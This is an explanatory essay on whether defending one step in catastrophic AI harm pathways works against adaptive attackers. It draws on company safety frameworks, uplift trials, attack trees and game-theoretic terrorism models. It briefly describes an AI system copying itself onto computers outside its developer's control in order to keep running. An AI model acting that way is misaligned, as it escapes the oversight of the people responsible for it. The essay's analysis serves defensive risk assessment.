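# Chokepoint arguments in catastrophic AI threat models, and how adaptive attackers defeat them

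## Harm pathways and the argument for defending one step

A chokepoint argument in artificial intelligence (AI) safety is an argument about where to put defences. People who make one start with a catastrophe that someone might cause with the help of an AI system, or that an AI system might cause without anyone intending it, and work out the steps that would lead there. They identify one step that looks indispensable and conclude that defending it gives most of the available protection. AI companies reason this way when they decide whether a new model is safe to release, and campaigners do so when they tell legislators what to regulate. But an adaptive adversary, an attacker who observes defences and changes plan in response, may find a route to the same harm that avoids the defended step.

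### Threat models and what they are for

The argument needs a threat model, which is an account of how a particular harm could come about, who or what would cause it, and where AI would help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes threat models in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". The term has a narrower meaning in computer security, where it implies an attacker. Some AI harms have no clear attacker, so Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers to speak of modelling risk pathways. A pathway is one complete sequence of steps from an intention, or from a model's behaviour, to a harm, and the same harm may have several pathways.

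Chin's biological example begins with a hazard, an AI tool for biological design that a developer has released. A malicious person uses the tool to help design a biological agent, then produces and releases the agent, and people die. Mapping these steps helps defenders see where a safeguard might go. They could act early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. In the cyber example, safeguards could go at the model, at the target's own defences, and after the attack, to contain the damage. For a sudden loss of control over a superintelligent system, Chin puts the safeguards mainly at the start, in decisions to halt development. Chin acknowledges that each diagram is limited to a single scenario and carries no probabilities. A step that looks unavoidable in one diagram may be absent from pathways that nobody has diagrammed.

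AI developers use threat models to decide what to test. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. It then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to take one of those paths, and runs early-warning tests for those specific threats. If a result exceeds an alert threshold, Google assesses the model more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually includes protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and restricting what users can do with the model.

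Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and they call for different tests because they assume different threat models. The first is whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. The second concerns novel weapons and a well-resourced team. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the company examined the risk from known weapons partly with long virology tasks. For novel weapons, it used, among other things, a sequence-design challenge that 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology had also attempted. The threat model also shapes the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched an earlier model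 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research.

Most of these tests try to estimate uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases an attacker's chance of success or the scale of harm. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic asks experts to develop scenarios with the model and rate them from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). Its biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2.

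A more direct method is to give the model to some people but not others and compare how they do. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes the largest randomised trial of this kind. The research group Active Site recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work. Models from mid-2025 gave no substantial uplift on the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but participants with access did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. One possible reading, and the starting point of the chokepoint argument, is that help with most of the steps changes little while some remaining step still stops people.

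Governments have begun to require this kind of analysis. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice that calls for them to specify the pathways through which a risk might materialise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. This approach is practical for regulators because an inspector can ask which steps a company considered and what it tested at each, whereas nobody can inspect a model for "catastrophe".

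The published analysis is often thin. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 16% on risk identification, which includes modelling how risks turn into harms. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better work than it publishes, but outsiders still have little information for checking a claim about the one step that matters.

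### Three harms

The chokepoint argument turns up in discussions of three quite different harms.

Biological weapons are the most developed case. The fear is that AI could help a small group make and release a pathogen that kills on the scale of a pandemic. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to give significant help with known weapons, though it says this is hard to be certain about.

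In cyber attacks, an AI system could find and exploit software flaws at a scale that human teams cannot match, including in systems that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* lists cyber operations among the misuse the company disrupted over the preceding months. OpenAI has announced that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, a level above the "High" rating of its earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model for that reason.

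The third harm is an AI system that copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control and finds the resources to keep running. The adversary may be the system itself, with no human intending damage. OpenAI added self-replication to its research categories in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI still describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

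### The four premises

In its full form the argument for defending one step has four premises:

  1. Necessity: every practical pathway to the harm uses the step.
  2. Difficulty: the step stops most attackers.
  3. Control: defenders can watch the step and block it at a tolerable cost.
  4. Persistence: the other three premises stay true after defenders act, attackers respond and technology changes.

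A step that satisfies necessity and control is a chokepoint.

Defending one step reduces risk more when every pathway to the harm requires that step. Suppose an attacker can choose between two pathways to the same harm, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with a 15% chance. If defenders halve the chance of success at a step that only the first pathway uses, that pathway's overall chance falls to 10%. The attacker then switches to the second, so the risk falls from 20% to 15%. If defenders instead halve the chance of success at a step common to both pathways, the attacker's best remaining chance is 10%, which is twice the reduction in risk.

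But a step is necessary only if every practical pathway to harm passes through it, including pathways the analyst has not thought of. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a threat model in which severe harm requires an AI system to have both situational awareness and stealth. The reviewers mapped the pathways themselves and pointed out that mundane unreliability could also cause severe harm.

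To call a step difficult is to make a claim about the people attempting it, including what they know, how skilled they are with their hands, and how often they fail. A step can be difficult even if nobody guards it. For example, a novice may fail at laboratory work because the skill is hard to learn from written instructions. Uplift bears most directly on the premise that a step is difficult, because a model that supplies the missing skill makes the step easier.

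A step can be necessary for an attack and still not be controllable. Laboratory work needs pipettes, but defenders can infer almost nothing about a buyer's intentions from an order for them, and a rule strict enough to stop a weapon-maker would also stop many biologists. To control a step, defenders need some way to tell attackers from legitimate users. The premise that a step is controllable must also account for the burden on legitimate users, because a control they find intolerable will not last.

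The premise that authors most often leave unstated is persistence, meaning that a chokepoint remains one after it is defended. A survey of pathways describes conditions before anyone has acted on its findings. Anthropic acknowledges this in its plans for known chemical and biological weapons, where it expects to keep meeting its own standard of safety but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

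### Reassurance and plans of action

People use the argument for two purposes, and the purposes call for different evidence.

One use of a chokepoint argument is to reassure people that the hard step still protects us. For example, Anthropic judges in its system card that Mythos 5.1 falls short of replacing rare expert talent, "which is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". This protection comes mainly from the difficulty of the step, so nobody has to build or staff anything for it to work. That is part of its appeal, but it is also a reason for caution, because the protection can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. The company's policy defines the threshold by scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier", and the word "currently" matters because the barrier may not last.

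The system card contains mixed evidence on how well the difficulty holds up. Expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced novel ideas and made errors that users without the relevant expertise tended to carry forward. In another exercise, five teams of biologists and language-model specialists each planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two teams included plant pathologists, while the biologists on the other three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of those teams on every measure. Five teams is a very small sample, and the exercise tested plans rather than laboratory work. Still, the result is some sign that scarce expertise is becoming a weaker barrier, at least for planning. Anthropic says its judgement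 is somewhat uncertain, and it kept additional biology safeguards in place, so it does not rest its case on the barrier alone.

A threshold of this kind is reached only when the barrier is gone. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes lower warning levels that would track how far a model has reduced the bottlenecks. The proposal makes sense if barriers wear down gradually. Someone would also have to decide which bottlenecks to watch, and Anthropic says that weapons development processes "frequently have many bottlenecks".

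The other purpose is to propose defending a particular step. IFP calls synthetic DNA "the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain" and wants governments to require synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA check what customers order and who they are. How difficult the step is hardly matters for this plan. Ordering DNA is easy, and IFP wants it to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers. The plan requires necessity, meaning that attackers have to take this step, and control, meaning that someone can stop them when they try. IFP limits its claim of necessity to "almost every pathway".

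Evidence for one use does not support the other. A trial in which most novices fail at laboratory work supports reassurance, but it does not show that anyone could police that work. Similarly, a step that every attacker must take is not reassuring if it is easy and nobody is watching it.

Both uses need persistence, though over different periods. Reassurance about a model's capabilities may not hold for the next model, so companies repeat their tests. The IFP essay, written by people who helped to fund the trial with 153 novices, says the trial will more likely than not be the last null result of its kind. The essay proposes screening as a defence until vaccines, protective equipment and other measures can remove the danger of a pandemic. Screening therefore has to work for years, against people who know that it exists.

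### Why policymakers like a single step

Money, staff and political attention are scarce, so it is easier to win support for one priority than for ten. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 other points at which defenders could intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and judged none of them as promising as DNA synthesis. A minister who can pass only one bill on the subject will find such a ranking very useful.

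Defending a single step also gives legislators a definite group of firms to regulate. About 70% of the roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the European Union, so a few governments could cover most of the market. Some of these companies want a mandate because firms that already screen bear a cost that their competitors avoid. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent.

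Defending one step also makes progress easier to measure. IFP wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and an auditor could check that figure. Few goals in AI safety are so concrete. Stelling and colleagues found that every company they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. OpenAI has made measurability a condition for treating a capability as relevant to risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

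These are good reasons to prefer a step that defenders can count and regulate, but they all concern how well defenders can control that step. Attackers may still be able to avoid a step that has few suppliers, a clear target and good audit results. IFP acknowledges that even with 80% or 90% of providers screening, a small risk remains that an attacker obtains the DNA, and it asks for controls at other steps as well.

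## What counts as a chokepoint

People often call a step a chokepoint when they mean only that it is necessary, or only that it is controllable, although a chokepoint has to be both. They also confuse chokepoints with two other things:

  - A rate-limiting step (the term comes from chemistry) is the one that costs an attacker the most time or causes the most failures. It may lie on only one pathway among several.
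  - A single point of failure is a part whose failure is enough, on its own, to make a whole system fail.

A chokepoint does not have to be rate-limiting. Any necessary step is a single point of failure for the attacker, because the attack cannot go ahead without it. But defenders who rely on blocking only one step give their own defence a single point of failure, even when they have chosen the step well, because no other safeguard remains if the block fails.

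The word also has looser uses. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, calls both safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis "critical choke points" in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Both can be chokepoints, since an attacker may need several steps. But whether using an AI model is necessary depends on how one describes the harm. "AI-enabled" weapons development requires it by definition, while biological weapons do not, since governments built them long before such models existed. CSIS also holds that no single intervention is sufficient.

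### Attack trees and cut sets

Engineers developed the tools for finding necessary steps while studying accidents. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault tree analysis in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top of the tree and works backwards to its causes, joining them with gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any cause below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if every cause below it does. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the American nuclear regulator, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA.

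In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) put an attacker's goal at the top instead. One of his examples is opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. These are alternatives, so an OR gate joins them. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers, so an AND gate joins those two steps. In its simplest form, an attack tree is an OR over pathways, each of which is an AND over steps.

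Analysts usually leave out steps that an attacker could skip and still reach the goal. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) calls the remaining steps a minimal attack, which corresponds to a pathway. A step is necessary if it belongs to every minimal attack. Suppose a harm has two pathways, one through steps A, B and C and the other through A and D. Blocking A closes both. Defenders who cannot block A must block D and either B or C.

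Engineers use the term "minimal cut set" for a smallest combination of events that brings about the top event. A minimal cut set of size one is a single point of failure, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. For attacks, the term's meaning depends on which top event the analyst chooses. If the top event is "the attack succeeds", a minimal cut set is a whole pathway, such as A and D. If the top event is "the attack fails", it is a smallest group of steps that defenders could block to close every pathway. The second sense is the useful one for defenders, and under it a necessary step is a cut set of size one. Stamatelatos and colleagues derive the same groups from the original tree and suggest calling them "minimal prevention sets".

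Military planners came to a similar idea through railways. Schrijver's *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012) describes a secret report that T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force in 1955 on disrupting the Soviet rail system. Their model had 44 railway districts and 105 links between them. At most 163,000 tons could travel from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe, and Harris and Ross found a cut, a set of links whose destruction would stop all the traffic, with exactly that capacity. They labelled it "The bottleneck". Such a bottleneck can contain many links, and a network may have no single link whose loss would stop all the traffic. Harris and Ross also criticised specialists who pictured a network as a bundle of separate lines, because there may still be another route after all those lines are destroyed.

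This work began the study of network interdiction, in which one side has limited means to disrupt another side's network. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) lists drug interdiction and the protection of infrastructure among later uses of network interdiction. *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) considers an interdictor who uses fixed resources to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible, which is much the same aim that defenders against AI misuse have.

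A tree may not include every pathway. Schneier advises analysts to give the tree to another person, who may add to it, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. He accepts that they may still miss an attack. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Some harms hardly fit a tree. Chin separates linear risks, including biological weapons, from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact through feedback loops. In the non-linear cases, there may be no fixed sequence of steps to interrupt.

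### Four steps and two pathways

Consider an attack with four steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The attacker needs all four, so the chance that the whole pathway succeeds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

| Step | Chance of success | Pathway if defenders halve that chance | Pathway if the step becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
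| 3 | 0.1 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 7.2% |

Halving an attacker's chance of success at any step halves their overall chance of success. Step 3 is by far the hardest, but that alone is not a reason to spend money on it. Defenders should look for the step where halving the chance costs least, which may well be an easy one.

A step's difficulty matters far more for uplift. An AI system that raises the chance of success at step 3 from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the attacker's overall chance by five, to 18%. One that makes step 1 certain raises the overall chance by only a ninth. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two importance measures that engineers use for these effects, one for how far risk falls when an event cannot happen and one for how far it rises when the event is sure to happen. In this example, preventing any of the four steps reduces the attacker's chance of success to zero,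 while making a step certain raises it to between 4% and 36%, depending on the step.

Defenders sometimes have more reason to protect the hardest step. The table assumes that a safeguard stops a fixed share of the people who would otherwise get past a step. If it instead takes five percentage points off a step's chance of success, using it at step 3 halves the whole pathway's chance of success, while using it at step 1 lowers that chance by less than 6%. The effect of a delay depends on whether steps can overlap. When steps must follow one another, a month's delay at any of them delays the whole attack by a month. When an attacker can work on several at once, delaying a short step may achieve nothing, because the attacker is still waiting for the longest one.

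Now suppose the attacker has a second pathway with a 2% chance of success. Defenders safeguard a step found only on the first pathway, cutting that pathway's chance tenfold, from 3.6% to 0.36%. Switching to the second pathway still gives the attacker a 2% chance, so the attacker's best chance falls by only 44%. A much weaker safeguard that cut the first pathway's chance to 2% would have lowered the attacker's best chance just as much. If the safeguarded step is on both pathways, their chances fall to 0.36% and 0.2%, and the attacker's best chance falls by 90%.

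The second pathway also changes which kinds of uplift matter. Help that raises its chance of success from 2% to 3% is useless to an attacker who already has a 3.6% option, but after defenders have guarded the first pathway, the same help increases the risk by half. A developer who tests a model only on the pathway that looks best today could therefore miss a change that matters later.

Schneier's safe example shows the same pattern in dollar costs. The cheapest way in without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead.

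### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the attacker always picks the better pathway. This is standard for attack trees but not for fault trees, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, point out. At an OR gate in an attack tree, analysts take the highest probability among the alternatives. In a fault tree they calculate the probability that at least one of the alternatives occurs, because components do not choose how to fail. The effect of guarding only the first pathway depends heavily on which kind of behaviour one expects:

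| Attacker's behaviour | Chance before | Chance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the first pathway regardless | 3.6% | 0.36% | 90% |
| Picks a pathway at random | 2.8% | 1.2% | 58% |
| Tries both pathways independently | 5.5% | 2.4% | 57% |
| Picks the better pathway | 3.6% | 2.0% | 44% |

If the guarded step lies on both pathways, the reduction is about 90% in every row. A truly necessary step is appealing partly because defenders do not need to predict which pathway attackers will choose. For any other step, defenders do need to predict this, and the outcome also depends on whether attackers learn about the safeguard before they choose.

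Anyone who multiplies results from separate tests also assumes, often without saying so, that success at one step is independent of success at the next. But real attackers differ in skill. Suppose that one in ten is an expert, that only experts get past step 3, and that experts always succeed at step 4. Tested separately on all attackers, the two steps could still have success rates of 0.1 and 0.5. But the pathway would now succeed 7.2% of the time, twice the original figure, because everyone who reaches step 4 is an expert. For the same reason, a safeguard at step 4 that stopped only novices would not lower that figure.

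The example also allows only one attempt, and an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance than 3.6%.

### How far one input can replace another

A step can fall between necessary and avoidable, because an attacker may be able to replace only part of an input, or replace all of it with something worse. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If coal becomes 10% more expensive relative to gas, the elasticity is 0.5 for a power company that lowers its ratio of coal to gas by 5%, and 2 for one that lowers it by 20%.

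A common formula makes output Y depend on two inputs, x and y:

Y = (a·xʳ + (1 − a)·yʳ)^(1/r)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra units of one add nothing without more of the other. As the elasticity grows towards infinity, the formula approaches a weighted sum, in which either input can replace the other.

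An input can be a chokepoint only if the elasticity of substitution is one or less. Output then falls to zero if either input is missing, so both are necessary. When the elasticity is above one, a producer can do without one input by using more of the other. Multiplying probabilities, as in the four-step example, corresponds to an elasticity of exactly one. The attacker cannot skip a step but can make up for a loss at one step by improving at another. If defenders halve the chance of success at step 1, the attacker can restore the original 3.6% by raising step 3 from 0.1 to 0.2. Attackers can therefore compensate even when every step is necessary, and they have the most room to do so at the hard steps, where the chance of success is lowest.

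How easily an input can be replaced depends on the attacker. Schneier recommends combining an attack tree with knowledge of the attackers, who differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. A lone novice may have no substitute for a product that a well-funded laboratory could make for itself. Substitution can also become easier over time, as people find new suppliers and learn other methods.

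### Weakest links and best shots

Elasticity describes how inputs combine for one producer. The efforts of many people, or many safeguards, can also combine into protection in different ways. Economists had traditionally added the contributions together, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules can apply. In a weakest-link problem, the total protection equals the smallest contribution, and in a best-shot problem it equals the largest.

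Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) recount Hirshleifer's metaphor for the weakest link in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*. The inhabitants of a circular island each build a stretch of dike. The lowest stretch determines everyone's protection, so making a high stretch higher wastes effort. A search for a cure is an example of a best-shot problem, since one success is enough and failed attempts do no harm.

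Governments that have to protect many targets are in the same position as the islanders. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton, the Irish Republican Army announced, "We only have to be lucky once." *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models this asymmetry by assuming that the defenders' protection depends on their weakest effort, while the attackers' success depends on their best one.

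The advantage is reversed along a single pathway, where the attacker has to get through every step and the defenders need only one safeguard to hold. Defenders thus face a weakest-link problem across pathways and something close to a best-shot problem along each of them. A chokepoint is valuable because one good safeguard there covers every pathway, which removes the weakest-link problem. If the step turns out to be avoidable, strengthening its safeguard doesn't improve overall protection, because the attacker can take a pathway that bypasses it.

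The attacker sometimes has less of an advantage than the slogan implies. Arce and colleagues analyse a game in which a terrorist group has a conventional method of attack and a more efficient one, and both sides commit their forces at the same time. In equilibrium the group attacks at most one target, sometimes attacks none, and does not always use the more efficient method. Defenders who can conceal or vary their safeguards make it harder for the attacker to know which pathway is best. This is harder to do when the safeguard is a published legal requirement.

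### Three hard cases

Some steps are necessary but easy. Most people who apply for a passport get one, but because travellers need one to cross most borders, a border is still a sensible place to look for a fugitive. In the numerical example, suppose that step 1 lies on both pathways. Attackers have a 0.9 probability of getting past it, and a safeguard that cuts this to 0.09 removes 90% of the risk. Ranking the steps by difficulty or by potential uplift would still put this one last.

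Other steps are hard but avoidable. Schneier's example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users in the 1990s worried about whether their encryption keys were long enough. Breaking the encryption would have been extremely hard, but attackers didn't need to, because it was much easier to get the message or the passphrase from the user's own computer. Schneier compares longer keys to an enormous stake in the ground that defenders hope the enemy will run into, when a lower fence all the way round would protect them better. If few serious attackers would attempt a step, the fact that it defeats nearly everyone who does is weak evidence of safety.

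The third case is a step that is necessary but invisible to defenders. An attacker has to plan the attack, for example, but can do so at home with published papers or an AI model on a private computer, so defenders have no order to screen and no supplier to regulate. They can sometimes watch a neighbouring step that leaves a trace, such as a purchase. They can also make a step harder without seeing who attempts it, as a thicker safe door slows every burglar. If they can do neither, the step protects people only while it stays difficult, and defenders may not notice when people start to succeed because they do not see the failed attempts.

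## How attackers respond to a defended step

Switching to another pathway is only one way attackers respond to a defended step. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains that governments intend defensive measures to make attacks either more expensive or less likely to succeed, and that attackers look for ways to limit both effects. Much of the evidence about these responses comes from terrorism, because governments have spent decades guarding airports, embassies and borders against organised groups.

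### Ways to respond

An attacker who meets a new defence has at least six options, according to *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018). They can switch to another tactic or target, hide from the defence, avoid it while keeping the same target and location, attack it, absorb its effects, or reorganise to make up for those effects. *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), the report of an earlier RAND project led by Jackson, gives historical examples from Palestinian armed groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in South-East Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA).

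The IRA responded to defenses by moving operations from heavily guarded areas to less guarded ones and by switching from bombing to sniping. An attacker may also switch because a method is hard, even if nobody is defending against it. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemical weapons after its biological ones failed.

Jemaah Islamiyah avoided border controls by using forms of transport with laxer checks or by crossing in secret. Crossing the border was still a necessary step, but its members could choose how to do it. Defenders therefore need to control a chokepoint everywhere an attacker could take the necessary step.

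Other responses don't avoid the defence, so attackers can use them even when the defended step lies on every pathway. When security forces looked for people of a certain description, all four groups used people who did not fit it. The IRA attacked a defence directly in 1992, when it bombed Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory. It also had enough people and resources at home to absorb the effects of many defences there, but its small, isolated cells in Britain found this harder. Jemaah Islamiyah reorganised, leaving some of its activities in the Philippines to local groups that fitted in better.

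Attackers can also wait. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose this chance changes daily and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. An attacker with a threshold of 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One with a threshold of 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. Defenders who know only the success rate cannot tell whether the defence is weak or the attacker is patient. Waiting may be especially attractive when technology is improving, because someone who gets no help from today's AI models may get it from a later one with weaker safeguards.

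### Estimates that attackers can read

Brown and Cox object to how the US Department of Homeland Security has estimated terrorism risk. The method multiplies three factors: the probability of an attack, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and the consequences of success. It is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. It suits earthquakes and faulty valves because their behaviour does not depend on anyone's estimate of it. Terrorists may learn the estimate, or infer it from where the guards are, and plan accordingly.

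Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might choose the third, avoiding the top two because defenders are probably ready for them and the bottom two because they look too hard. The ranking is then self-defeating, because the attacks at the top have no chance of happening. But an attacker who has little idea what would work might trust the defenders' judgement and attempt whichever attack they rate most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and Brown and Cox note that a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

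Attackers can get similar information from AI companies' published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities each company is worried about. But publicity can also help defenders. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about countermeasures may deter attackers, whereas it has no effect on random failures.

Past attacks can also mislead defenders, as another of Brown and Cox's hypothetical examples shows:

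| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, and it looks harder in the bottom row only because elite attackers mostly chose type A. Defenders who see only that row would strengthen their protection against type A. If this drives attackers to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

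### Concentrating or hedging

Defenders can misallocate resources even if they keep their estimates secret. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker must choose between plans A and B, which could be attacks on two port cities. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city would kill a million people. Defenders can protect one city heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting deaths in either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, not about how many people die.

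Splitting the defence between plans A and B can save more lives than defending only against B, even though B is twice as likely to work. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 0.6 chance that it will, in which case the attacker carries it out. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which has a 0.3 chance of success. Defending only against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

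Concentrating on B is right after all if nothing the attacker can learn would change the choice of plan. For example, research might shift the estimate for B to 0.4 or 0.8, and the estimate for A to 0.25 or 0.35. B is then still the better plan whatever the attacker learns, so defenders should put all their resources there. The expected number of deaths in each case is:

| Defence | Research cannot change the attacker's choice | Attacker can find out whether B will work |
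|---|---|---|
| B only | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Defenders may not know which column applies. On these figures, defending only B leads to fewer expected deaths than splitting the defence, unless they think there is more than a 62.5% chance that the attacker can find out whether B will work. Brown and Cox recommend the option with the least bad worst case, which here is splitting the defence. This guards against a well-informed attacker, but it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker knows no more than the defenders.

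Brown and Cox also suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. 28% of the time, an attacker who could check both plans would find that neither would work and would not attack. But this prevents only attacks that would have failed. The chance of a successful attack is 72%, the same as when the attacker can check only B, and higher than the 60% when the attacker can check neither.

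A safeguard at a step common to both plans would avoid this dilemma, because it would work no matter what the attacker learned. The example therefore supports looking for a chokepoint, but not assuming that the most promising plan contains one.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Brown and Cox were criticising *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend probabilistic methods as one useful tool among several and regard expected losses as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues argue that every probability depends on what the estimator knows, for terrorism as for natural hazards. This is a reasonable defence of using probabilities. Officials dividing a budget between many threats need some way to compare them, and an explicit number is easier to challenge than a hunch.

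Brown and Cox use probabilities too, and they accept that analysts could use decision trees to model what an attacker might learn. The disagreement is over whether analysts should estimate how likely the attacker is to choose each attack by asking experts or by working it out from what the attacker wants and knows.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) uses a defender–attacker–defender model. The defenders invest in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defenders then act to limit the harm. The model uses probabilities for things that neither side chooses, such as whether an attack works as planned, but treats the choice of attack as the attacker's decision. Analysts work backwards, finding the defenders' best response to each attack, then the attacker's best option under each investment, and finally the investment that leaves the defenders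 best off.

In the two-port example, the best defence depends on the attacker's aims. Suppose the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences, and cannot do any research. If the defenders protect only the city that plan B targets, plan B would kill an expected 60,000 people and plan A 300,000, so the attacker switches to A. If the defenders protect both cities lightly, the attacker's best option is B, with 120,000 expected deaths. Splitting the defence is now much better, even though the attacker has learned nothing new about whether either plan would work. The defenders might do better still by keeping some money for medical care that could reach either city.

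An attacker can also keep the same target but put in more or less effort. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, show that stronger defence can make attackers try harder, to make up for a lower chance of success, or try less hard, because attacking has become less worthwhile. Both effects appear in a simple model where an attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). Here a is the attacker's effort, d is the defenders' spending, and success is worth 100 to the attacker in the same units. For d up to 100, the attacker's best choice is a = 10√d − d, which rises until d reaches 25 and then falls.

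| Defenders' spending | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

If the defenders raise their spending from 4 to 25, the attacker tries harder, so the chance of success falls to 50% rather than the 39% it would reach if effort stayed the same. If spending then rises from 25 to 64, the attacker tries less hard, and the chance falls to 20% rather than 28%. A test against a fixed level of effort may therefore overstate the effect of a modest safeguard and understate that of a strong one.

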